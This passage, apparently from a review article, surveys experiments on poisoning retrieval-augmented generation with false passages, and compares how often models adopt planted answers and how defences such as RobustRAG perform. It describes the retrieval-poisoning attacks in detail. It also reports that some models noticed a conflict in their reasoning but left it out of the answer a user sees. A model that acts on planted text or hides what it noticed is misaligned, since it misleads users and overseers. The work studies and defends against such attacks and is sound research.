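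Wrong answers also became more assertive. On a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.165 points higher with one false passage than with none, and 1.607 points higher with three. Llama's increases were 0.873 and 1.591. Because the scale ends at 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers must have averaged below 0.4 with clean passages and above 1.6 with three false ones. Part of the increase may come from the poor quality of the clean passages, since a reply that correctly said a passage lacked the answer would count as both wrong and hedged.

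In the published examples, the amount of false evidence needed to change a model's answer varied by question. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, a model changed its answer from 86 billion to 97 billion when two of the three passages were false. When asked to name a neoconservative politician called Donald, a model still gave the correct answer, Rumsfeld, with two false passages but switched to Trump with three. The answer that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion never changed.

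### Earlier tests with planted Wikipedia pages

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) ran an early large test on SQuAD in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*. They added the dataset's paragraphs to a collection of a million Wikipedia passages, along with false versions written by paid workers or a text-generation program. For each question, BM25 retrieved five passages, and a reader model could only answer by copying text from them. These are the results for DeBERTa-V3, the best of the five readers tested.

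| False passages added | Number | True passage in the top five | False answer in the top five | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.0% | – | 62.3% |
| Written by people | 2,023 | 74.2% | 44.6% | 58.2% |
| Names changed by a program | 18,233 | 48.9% | 48.8% | 48.7% |
| All untargeted kinds together | about 40,000 | 45.6% | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| Aimed at the test questions | 10,101 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 29.5% |

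Accuracy differed by 19 points between the last two rows. The targeted passages did more harm because they showed the reader a false answer for 73% of questions instead of 53%. The loss of true evidence can't explain the difference, since the search found the true passage equally often in both rows. When Pan and colleagues increased the number of false versions per paragraph, accuracy fell steadily, and it fell faster for targeted versions.

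They also tested people on 500 questions, each paired with the true passage and either three false versions of it or three unrelated passages. Paid workers scored 86.6% on exact match with unrelated passages and 69.1% with false versions, while DeBERTa-V3 scored 87.3% and 75.0%. Most answers remained correct even when false passages outnumbered true ones three to one. However, the false passages contained less relevant misinformation than that ratio suggests, because many edits changed facts that had nothing to do with the question.

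The percentage of false passages in the whole collection is an even less informative measure of how much false text the model reads. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar test on Natural Questions, with one false document per question. These documents made up at most 0.02% of a collection of 21 million passages. But the retriever selects passages for their relevance to the question, so false passages can be a tiny share of the collection and still make up a large share of the context.

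In *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on Natural Questions changed as they falsified more Wikipedia articles, from one up to 100. They retrieved 100 passages per question. In every passage from a falsified article, a program replaced the correct answer with another name, date or number of the same type. They tested two systems, FiD and ATLAS, both trained to answer from many passages at once. They used only questions that the system answered correctly beforehand, so accuracy at zero falsified articles is 100% by definition. The comparison dataset, TriviaQA, consists of questions from trivia websites.

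| Articles falsified | FiD, Natural Questions | ATLAS, Natural Questions | FiD, TriviaQA | ATLAS, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 69.4% | 87.0% | 91.6% |
| 2 | 33.0% | 55.4% | 79.4% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 35.9% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| 10 | 9.3% | 24.3% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% | 32.6% |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 29.3% |

Falsifying one article out of a possible 100 halved the number of Natural Questions questions that FiD answered correctly. This is weak evidence of extreme sensitivity, because one article can supply many of the 100 passages, including most of those that contain the answer. Accuracy fell much more slowly on TriviaQA, where answers appear in more passages. It also fell more slowly when Weller and colleagues falsified individual passages instead of whole articles. Beyond about 40 falsified articles, accuracy leveled off because hardly any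 passages with the true answer remained.

Some answers stayed correct even when 100 articles were corrupted. Weller and colleagues examined 20 such cases from TriviaQA and found that FiD had answered from parametric knowledge in 65% of them. In the other 35%, the true answer was still in the text because the program that replaced answers had missed another form of it, such as "Charleston" for the dance.

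### A defence that searches for other sources

Weller and colleagues' defence relies on the same fact appearing in more than one Wikipedia article. For example, someone who falsifies Barack Obama's birthplace in the article on him may leave it correct in the article on his mother.

1. GPT-3 writes about ten different questions that should have the same answer as the original.
2. The system retrieves 100 passages for each new question and answers again.
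3. It treats an answer as confident if more than five of the retrieved passages contain it.
4. If the answer to the original question is confident, the system keeps it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the confident answers from the other searches.

The defence raised FiD's accuracy on Natural Questions from 50.1% to 63.9% with one falsified article, from 17.5% to 29.7% with five, and from 2.6% to 9.1% with 100. FiD's largest gain, 19.4 points, came on TriviaQA with 100 falsified articles. The defence works better on TriviaQA because more pages repeat the answer.

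The defence's weakness comes from step 3, which counts how many passages contain an answer. A false answer that appears in six passages passes this test as easily as a true one. The published tables also start at one falsified article, so they don't show how many correct answers the defence loses when no articles are falsified.

### When extra passages help

In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding more text reduces the effect of a false passage. They used three kinds of passage: adversarial passages, which support a wrong answer; untouched passages, which come from the ordinary collection; and guiding passages, which support the correct answer. A language model wrote both the adversarial and the guiding passages.

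Su and colleagues kept one adversarial passage in the context and added more and more untouched ones, but scores on Natural Questions barely improved. When they fixed the total at ten passages, every model's scores fell as the number of adversarial passages rose from one to five. Adding two or four guiding passages offset much of the damage, and helped most when the context had many adversarial passages. They suggest that the number of adversarial passages matters more than their share of the context.

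One of their examples suggests a more specific explanation. The question is how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, and the planted one is 24. Four of the ten retrieved passages give the planted answer, and none of the other six gives the number of episodes in season 4. One is a footnote about missing viewer ratings, three report renewals for other seasons, and one is about crossovers with another series. The last covers season 1, which had 24 episodes and at one point had an order for 23. So although only 40% of the passages are false, they are the only ones that answer the question. Adding ten more footnotes would lower that share to 20%, but every passage that answered the question would still be false. A program that searched for "23" would find it in the passage about season 1 and wrongly report that the context still supported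 the right answer.

Su and colleagues also tested models with a single adversarial passage and no others. The model had to choose among the correct answer, the planted one and "I don't know", so any wrong answer meant it had adopted the planted one. The table is recalculated from their precision and recall figures for Natural Questions.

| Model | Correct without passages | Correct with the false passage | Planted answer | "I don't know" |
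|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 35% | 52% | 13% |

GPT-4o kept more correct answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but adopted the planted answer more than twice as often, so which model did better depends on how answers are scored. The test was probably easier than one with open questions, because the correct answer was always among the options.

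When the prompt invited the models to reject a misleading passage, accuracy rose from 58% to 86% for GPT-4o and from 35% to 44% for Llama 3 8B, but fell from 48% to 37% for the older GPT-3.5. The prompt also added answer options of the form "the context is wrong, and the answer is A", which may explain part of the gains.

### Retrieval depth and a second database

Searching deeper or adding another source can bring more true evidence into the context. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. They used 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of Bing search questions, so the results don't cover SQuAD or Natural Questions. They ran all 432 combinations of dataset, retriever, search depth, databases, passage length, overlap between passages and answering model, then used regression to estimate the average effect of each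 setting with the others held fixed.

Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of a planted document reaching the context by 9.2 percentage points and lowered the abstention rate by 5.4 points. Models apparently answer more often when given more text, whether or not the text is reliable. The effect on attack success varied with the dataset and retriever. Retrieving more passages often raised attack success with BM25, but less so with retrievers that ranked the planted documents lower.

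The researchers also compared one poisoned database, the same database plus a clean copy, and two poisoned copies.

| Change | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a clean copy to the poisoned database | −4.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Then poison the copy as well | +6.2 points | −6.6 points |

The changes nearly cancel out, which makes sense because two poisoned copies contain about the same mix of true and false text as one. A clean copy therefore gives only modest protection. Switching the answering model from Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b raised attack success by 16.9 points, almost four times as much as the clean copy lowered it.

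### Why the curves have different shapes

Damage can jump at the first false passage, rise steadily, or stay low until false passages outnumber true ones. The same model can show more than one of these patterns, as a simplified example illustrates. Suppose the context has five passages and the model knows nothing about the subject. One kind of model picks at random from the passages that answer the question and repeats that passage's answer. Another kind gives the answer that most passages support. The table shows how often each would adopt the planted answer, first when all the other passages are true and relevant, and then when only one other passage is true and relevant and the rest are off topic.

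| False passages of five | Others all true: random pick | Others all true: majority | One other true: random pick | One other true: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 50% | tie |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With plenty of true passages, picking at random gives a straight line and following the majority gives a threshold at three. With only one true passage, both models show an early jump. The example leaves out memory and differences in how convincing the passages are, but it helps explain the published curves.

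FiD's curve on Natural Questions drops by half at the first step. The true answer appears in few articles, and the horizontal axis counts articles, which can each hold many passages, so one step can affect many passages. FiD also rarely answers from memory instead of the passages.

GPT-4o's override rate in Yigit-Sert's test rises a little with each additional false passage, as does the fooled rate in Fasolino's corrected FEVER test. These rates are averages over many questions, so they can rise steadily even if the answers to individual questions change suddenly. In the published examples, the answer about the brain was wrong with two false passages, the answer about Rumsfeld was wrong only with three, and the answer about Harvard was never wrong.

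Scores in *Magic Mushroom* fell steeply only above 50% noise, probably because several copies of the true evidence remained at the middle noise levels. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark may have a similar threshold. On SQuAD, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 21% with an average of 2.2 false texts in five and 91% with an average of 4.8. But there are no results for averages in between, and an average of 2.2 could include some questions with five false texts and others with none.

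What a model remembers from training determines how high its error curve can go. Yigit-Sert selected questions that the model could answer without passages, and GPT-4o still got 43% of them right when all three passages were false. FiD got 2.6% right with 100 falsified articles. If the passages are poor before any are falsified, the curve starts higher, as Yigit-Sert's first row shows, and looks flatter than it would with good passages.

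To make curves comparable, a tester can count two things in every context, the passages that support the planted answer (*f*) and those that support the true one (*t*), and plot the results against

$$s=\frac{f}{f+t}$$

as well as against the plain share of false passages. In the *Chicago Fire* example, *s* is 4/(4 + 0), or 100%, while the plain share is 40%. The report should also give *f* and *t* themselves, because one false passage against one true one may not have the same effect as five against five. Counting them is easier if each document carries a label from the start. Yang and colleagues tag every document in RAGSTRESS with its question, kind of corruption and severity, and use the tags to control which documents a query can reach, including in mixed knowledge bases.

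## Results when the falsehoods are more or less plausible

A falsified Super Bowl paragraph that names the New England Patriots is far more likely to fool a reader than one that names "September". Researchers have varied plausibility by changing either the distance between the false value and the true one or how believable the claim or the text around it is.

### Small errors and absurd ones

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied the size of the error in passages for nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, years, names and places. It multiplied numbers by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in steps of 20. For a true maximum dose of 30 mg, the ten false versions would be 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg. A language model altered names and places at three levels of implausibility. "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn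 Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface", and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, "Marisole" or "Miameme".

Six models answered each question closed-book and then with one document. The first three result columns cover cases where the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the opposite case.

| Model | Adopted the false value | Kept the right answer | Gave neither | Accepted a correct document |
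|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

A model that ignored every document would never adopt a false value, so the last column is as important as the first. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o adopted false values about twice as often. The figures are for the 2024 versions of both models, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

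The paper also lists a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o, exactly half of the adoption rates above. The total used to calculate these figures apparently also includes, with equal weight, the cases in which the document was right. Quoting them as adoption rates would therefore understate how often the models adopted false answers.

Adoption fell as the error grew. Wu and colleagues present this result as graphs with fitted lines, so exact rates for each factor are hard to read. The lines also differ between kinds of question, probably because the same factor can produce an absurd value in one subject and an ordinary one in another. For example, multiplying by 0.8 turns the men's Olympic 100-metre record of 9.63 seconds into 7.70 seconds, which no human could run, but turns a 30 mg dose into 24 mg, which looks ordinary. Numerical distance is therefore a usable measure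 of plausibility within one kind of question but a poor one across several.

### How confidence affects adoption

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer. The more confident the model was, the less often it gave the document's value as its answer. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the kind of question.

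Suppose a model takes the document's value in 70% of cases where its confidence is 20%. With a slope of −0.45, the expected rate at 80% confidence is

$$70\%-0.45\times(80\%-20\%)=43\%$$

With a slope of −0.1, a confident model adopts the false value 64% of the time. The 70% starting point is invented, but in this calculation a confident model still adopts many false values even with the steepest slope.

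Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Llama 3's closed-book answers had an average confidence of 73%, but only 23% of them were correct. For GPT-4o the figures were 68% and 47%. A model that keeps its confident answers when a document contradicts them will therefore keep many wrong ones, even when the document is correct.

When the four next most similar documents were added to the context, GPT-4o adopted the falsehood in 38% of cases instead of 58%, and Claude Opus in 24% instead of 29%. The added documents also made both models use correct documents less often. Claude Opus accepted correct documents in 90% of cases when it had one document and in 78% when it had five.

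### Believable claims and believable evidence

In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 had 33.7% accuracy with plausible contradictions and 71.8% with implausible ones, which seems to be direct evidence that plausibility matters. One of their examples concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

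However, the plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer. When GPT-5.2 gave the passage's answer, it failed to follow the instruction to use its own knowledge, but its answer was not necessarily false. The two sets of passages also differ in style, because a language model wrote the implausible ones and the plausible ones came from existing documents. The 38-point gap is good evidence that GPT-5.2 rejects nonsense more readily, but it doesn't measure how often the model accepts plausible falsehoods.

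In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the claim and its supporting evidence separately. Their 4,800 false claims, based on news articles, were of three types: overt falsehoods, which contradict known facts; mixed claims, which add false details to an accurate account; and subtle distortions, which stay close to the article but change its conclusion. GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave one set of fabricated evidence an average credibility of 3.27 out of 5 and another set 4.10. Models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

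| Model and evidence shown | Overt falsehood | Mixed claim | Subtle distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 1.19 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5, less credible set | 1.26 | 1.61 | 1.72 |
| GPT-5, more credible set | 2.86 | 3.65 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, none | 1.42 | 2.17 | 2.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, more credible set | 3.13 | 3.88 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, more credible set | 2.51 | 3.34 | 3.39 |

The more credible evidence raised GPT-5's ratings by 1.7 to 2 points, while the less credible evidence hardly changed them and sometimes lowered them. A model tested with crude falsehoods could therefore seem robust even though better-written ones would have misled it.

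The ratings are hard to convert into error rates because subtle distortions are partly true and a model may have no independent information about a recent news event. Human experts gave the more credible evidence an average rating of 3.79 and judged 89.5% of it credible, so the models may have been no easier to mislead than people.

### The same wrong value in a false and a true sentence

Wang and colleagues also compared their true statements about the wrong year, place or entity with false statements that support the same wrong answer. In the minimum-wage example, the false statement gives the 2016 figure as the 2015 figure. Their 959 multiple-choice questions cover minimum wages, other facts that vary with time or place, and people or things that share a name.

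On questions that the models could answer closed-book, the true statement about a different year led them to the wrong value in 29% of cases, and the false statement did so in 75%. Adding the correct statement cut these rates to 0.9% and 21%. This makes sense because figures for 2015 and 2016 can both be right, while two different figures for 2015 contradict each other.

The false statement misled the models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the correct one, but in only 3.9% when it came after.

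The models made mistakes with true statements partly because they failed to notice that the statements were about a different year, place or entity. In a separate task on 200 questions, they recognized this mismatch in only 62.4% of the statements. On the questions where they did recognize it, they still chose the wrong value 20.3% of the time when answering.

### RAGSTRESS: four kinds of damage at three levels

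Yang and colleagues built RAGSTRESS from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and tested five models on 700 of its questions. They damaged the reference articles in four ways:

- **Answer replaced.** The article names a wrong option as correct.
- **Contradiction added.** The right answer stays, and a new sentence asserts a wrong one.
- **Wrong digits.** A number in the answer gains, loses or swaps a digit, but the letter of the right option stays.
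- **Off-topic sentences added.** The right answer stays, followed by two or three sentences that don't help.

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three severity levels for each kind of damage. The last row comes from a search of the clean and damaged articles together.

| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
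| None (closed-book) | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Off-topic sentences added | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Wrong digits | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction added | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Answer replaced | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| All versions mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

The test has no option to abstain, so every answer that isn't correct counts as false. With replaced answers, the share of questions answered falsely therefore ranged from 25% for Opus 4.6 to 73% for Llama.

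Off-topic sentences lowered most models' accuracy by about one point. The article still contained the right answer, so there was little reason for accuracy to fall, though Yang and colleagues suggest that models discard off-topic content more easily than fluent misinformation. The exception was Llama, whose accuracy dropped to 89.1% when the added sentences were furthest from the subject. A retrieval failure is an unlikely cause, because the other four models used the same search and showed no extra drop.

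The result for wrong digits probably understates the harm too. Many MMLU answers contain no number, so this edit can't change them, and the published checks cover only the documents' format. On questions that do have numbers, a model can ignore the wrong number and copy the letter of the answer choice.

### Closed-book knowledge and robustness

Qwen3-32B beat Opus 4.6 by 4.5 points closed-book but scored 45 points lower with replaced answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that closed-book accuracy does not predict robustness. They measure the damage as the drop from clean accuracy:

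$$\Delta=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}$$

By this measure Llama and Qwen3-32B did about equally badly, dropping 71 and 70 points. But Llama could answer only 42% of the questions closed-book (without any articles), so much of its drop came from losing the help of the clean articles. Replaced answers reduced accuracy from the closed-book level by 36% for Llama, 40% for Sonnet 4, 35% for DeepSeek R1, 64% for Qwen3-32B and only 5% for Opus 4.6.

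Five models are too few to establish that knowledge and robustness are unrelated. Llama was weakest on both, so there could still be a link over a wider range of ability. The closed-book scores may also contain errors. The scoring program takes the first A, B, C or D in a reply, so it could misread a reply that opens with an explanation. That might be why Opus 4.6 scored eight points below the older Sonnet 4. But a few points of scoring error wouldn't remove the 45-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B.

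### Why moderate contradictions did the most damage

With contradictions, the middle level of severity was the most harmful.

| Contradiction | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 89.1% | 55.7% | 67.1% | 44.9% | 38.0% |
| Moderate | 88.4% | 41.1% | 59.7% | 35.7% | 23.1% |
| Obvious | 90.1% | 56.1% | 68.1% | 45.6% | 33.9% |

Calculated from the published rates, the gaps between moderate and obvious contradictions are 8 to 15 points for the four models other than Opus 4.6, with margins of error of about 5 points. This suggests that even the smaller dips in these models are not due to chance, although Yang and colleagues caution that some may be.

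The moderate sentences may persuade best because they sound confident, whereas the subtle ones hedge and the obvious ones are bold enough to arouse suspicion. But all five models read the same documents, written by one older model, Claude 3 Haiku. If its instructions for "moderate" happened to produce more direct or detailed contradictions, the accuracy of four models would dip together for that reason. Without human ratings of the sentences, the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

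Severity had almost no effect when the article simply named the wrong answer. Sonnet 4 scored 51.4%, 52.9% and 52.4% at the three levels, and no model's score varied by more than three points. This contrasts with ClashEval, where larger errors were less persuasive. Either the severity labels don't measure plausibility well, or plausibility matters less when an article names an answer letter and the model only has to copy it.

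### Why a mixed collection looks safer

In the mixed condition, the search covered the clean version and all twelve corrupted versions of every article. About 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted, yet every model did much better than with replaced answers alone.

The models received less false evidence than the 79% figure implies. Half of the damaged versions have only wrong digits or off-topic sentences, and another quarter contain both the right answer and a wrong one. If the search returned all damaged versions equally often, a typical context of five documents would have one clean article, two with minor damage, one with a contradiction and one with the answer replaced. If the contradictory article counts on both sides, four documents support the right answer and two support a wrong one, so 33% of the support is false. Those two documents might name different wrong options.

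In the other conditions, the search could reach only one version of each article, so no other version contradicted it. A good score on a mixed collection therefore doesn't show how well a system would answer a question for which every document is wrong. Even with the mixed, unaudited collection, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than they did closed-book, with no documents.

### How far to trust the RAGSTRESS figures

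The clean articles state the letter of the correct answer, and those with a replaced answer state a wrong letter just as directly. The benefit of clean articles and the harm of false ones may therefore both be larger here than in practice.

Multiple choice may have the opposite effect, because the right answer is always among the options and a model may recognise an answer it couldn't recall. These two effects could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either for this test.

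Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the corruptions, and two of the five models tested are also Claude models, which might find its style unusually convincing or unusually easy to spot. This can't fully explain Opus 4.6's lead, because Sonnet 4, the other Claude model, scored 22 points lower with the same replaced answers. The rankings of models and of kinds of damage are more reliable than the absolute rates, and Yang and colleagues also intend the benchmark to be used for rankings.

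### Misleading posts from Reddit

All of the falsehoods so far were created for experiments. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used material that people had posted online for their own reasons. They took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reduced its six-point verdicts to true or false, and used Google to find 16,331 related Reddit posts. Models judged each claim without documents, with posts retrieved from the whole collection, or with one post linked to that claim. The prompt warned that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong.

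| Model | Correct with no posts | Correct with five retrieved posts | Correct with one misleading post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 57.6% | 30.6% |

Part of the drop in the last column probably comes from selecting hard claims. GPT-4 read each claim with one post, and the post was labeled misleading if GPT-4's verdict was wrong. GPT-4 might have misjudged some of those claims with any post or none, and other models are likely to find the same claims difficult. A fair comparison needs closed-book accuracy on the same claims, not on the full set. Any reply other than a clear verdict also counted as wrong, so a model can score below the 50% expected from guessing without having been misled.

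The middle column is less affected by the labels and closer to ordinary use. Accuracy fell by one to six points, although for 45% of the claims at least one of the five posts was labelled misleading. On this evidence, natural misinformation did modest harm on average, and retrieval brought no benefit to offset it. The test can't be used to grade plausibility, but its examples suggest that obvious errors can still do harm. One post, which the researchers considered evidently misleading, made a false comparison between job growth in California and in the whole country, and it misled every system. Another post gave accurate job figures for 2024 when the claim was about the 2000s, the kind of mismatch that Wang and colleagues tested.

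### Do newer models resist better?

Some newer models resist falsehoods much better than older ones on facts they already know, but the improvement is uneven and often disappears when the falsehood is plausible or concerns something the model doesn't know. Lai and Huang (2026) show both patterns in *FutureBench*. They asked about news events and gave each model one fluent passage with a plausible false answer. In the prompt, they warned that the passage might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed.

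| Model | Known without a passage, older events | False answer adopted, older events | False answer adopted, events after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 42.7% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 62% | 33.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60% | 82.1% | 94.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 79.9% | 93.4% |

The first column is recalculated from the published counts. GPT-5.1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 partly because it could answer more of the questions without the passages, but that can't explain the difference between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Those two could answer about the same number alone, yet GPT-4.1 mini adopted the false answer more than twice as often. OpenAI trained o4-mini to reason before answering, which may have helped. GPT-5.1 also adopted false answers to questions it could answer alone. Its overall rate was 42.7%, so even if it adopted the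 false answer to every question it couldn't answer alone, it must have done the same for about a quarter of the others.

Without a passage, models correctly answered only 1 to 10% of questions about events after their training. They had little basis for rejecting a plausible false report, so a high adoption rate on these questions is weak evidence of poor judgment. It does mean that better recall of training data will not protect a RAG system when users ask about recent events.

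In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models from that year: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They chose 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models usually answered correctly, and wrote documents supporting the most plausible wrong answer to each. When the models had to choose an option and justify it, they usually followed the false document, and only about a third of their answers mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept the right answer most often. The models resisted FaithEval's false science passages much better, probably because those claims are more obviously wrong.

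In a second experiment, the models had to use the false document in a task such as writing a health leaflet. They flagged a conflict for nearly all of the least plausible documents but for only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. All five models followed this pattern, though GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Sonnet 5 refused more often. The plausibility scores came from the same five models, so part of the relation may be circular, because a model that rates a document as plausible is unlikely to flag it. Ratings by subject experts would be a better test.

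Models sometimes detected a problem but did not report it. The conflict appeared more often in the reasoning of Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen than in the justification that a user would see. Neither users nor tests that check only the final answer would detect this.

Other comparisons also give little reason to expect steady progress. In Wan and colleagues' test, GPT-5's belief in falsehoods with credible evidence was higher than Llama 3 8B's and only 0.16 to 0.27 points lower than that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models were generally worse at resisting misleading context, and that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the answer consistent with reality only 13.56% of the time. That test used misleading worked examples in the prompt instead of retrieved passages, so its rates don't apply to RAG.

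In NewsGuard's audits, the rate at which public chatbots repeated false news claims rose and then fell. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of over 28% for eleven tools in January 2026. These rates can't show whether the models themselves became more or less likely to accept false passages, because the 2026 audit used only ten false claims and the tools differ in how they search as well as in how they read.

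Jeripity Venkata and Zhou and colleagues found that the prompt also strongly affects how often recent models repeat a falsehood. There seem to be no published tests with false passages for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, and their good results on other tests are not enough to conclude that they resist plausible falsehoods.

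## Reducing the damage and testing whether it worked

Weller and colleagues searched for more sources, and Su and colleagues added true passages to the context. Other remedies work with whatever passages the search returns and change how the model combines them, when it answers from memory, which passages it receives, or what text it trained on. Most of these remedies make the model repeat fewer planted answers, but the number of correct answers rises much less, and accuracy on clean passages often falls.

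### Answering from each passage separately

In an ordinary RAG prompt, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, a method that limits this influence.

1. A program splits the retrieved passages into groups of one or more.
2. The model answers the question once for each group and sees only that group.
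3. The program extracts keywords from the answers and counts each keyword at most once per answer.
4. It keeps the keywords that appear in the most answers.
5. The model receives the question and these keywords, without any passages, and writes the final answer.

A second version of the method adds up the groups' next-word probabilities instead of counting keywords. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one group can change a word's total by at most 1.

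The idea can be understood as a simple vote. Suppose the context for the Super Bowl question has five passages, each in its own group. The false passages all name the New England Patriots, and the genuine ones lead the model to answer either "Broncos" or "I don't know".

| False passages | Votes for "Broncos" | Votes for "Patriots" | "I don't know" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Broncos |
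| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Broncos |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | tie |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Broncos |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Patriots |

Three votes out of five guarantee the result, whatever the other two passages contain. Two votes are enough only if the other genuine passages don't mislead the model. A passage about a different Super Bowl that the Patriots played in could turn 2–1 into 2–2. If *t* genuine passages lead to the right answer, *w* genuine passages lead to the planted one, and *f* passages are false, the right answer is certain to win only when

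$$t>f+w$$

This condition is hard to meet on Natural Questions, where usually only one of five retrieved passages gives the correct answer, so a single false passage would tie the vote. Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages but leave fewer votes. Six passages in groups of two give three votes, and two false passages in different groups would control two of them.

Xiang and colleagues define their guarantee for one question at a time. Let *R*′ be the set of all final answers the system could give if someone inserted up to *k*′ passages with any content at any position. If *M* scores an answer *r*′ against the reference answer *a*, the system is robust at level *τ* when

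$$M(r',a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every } r'\in R'$$

With right-or-wrong scoring, *τ* is 1 if the answer is correct in every such case and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of questions with *τ* = 1. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG had 71% clean accuracy and 38% certified accuracy. Ordinary RAG had 69% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy. The experiments mainly allowed one false passage out of ten.

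The 38% is a minimum, so more answers may well survive a particular false passage. It also describes a test set, because calculating it requires the reference answer. A user with a new question can't find out whether the guarantee covers that question.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, tested the keyword version on 100 questions from Natural Questions. They gave each question ten passages from either Google Search or Wikipedia and made one of the ten false. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary RAG and the second for RobustRAG.

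| Model and source of passages | Correct, clean | Correct, one false passage | Planted answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Google | 62% → 51% | 52% → 49% | 9% → 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Google | 64% → 62% | 41% → 58% | 11% → 2% |
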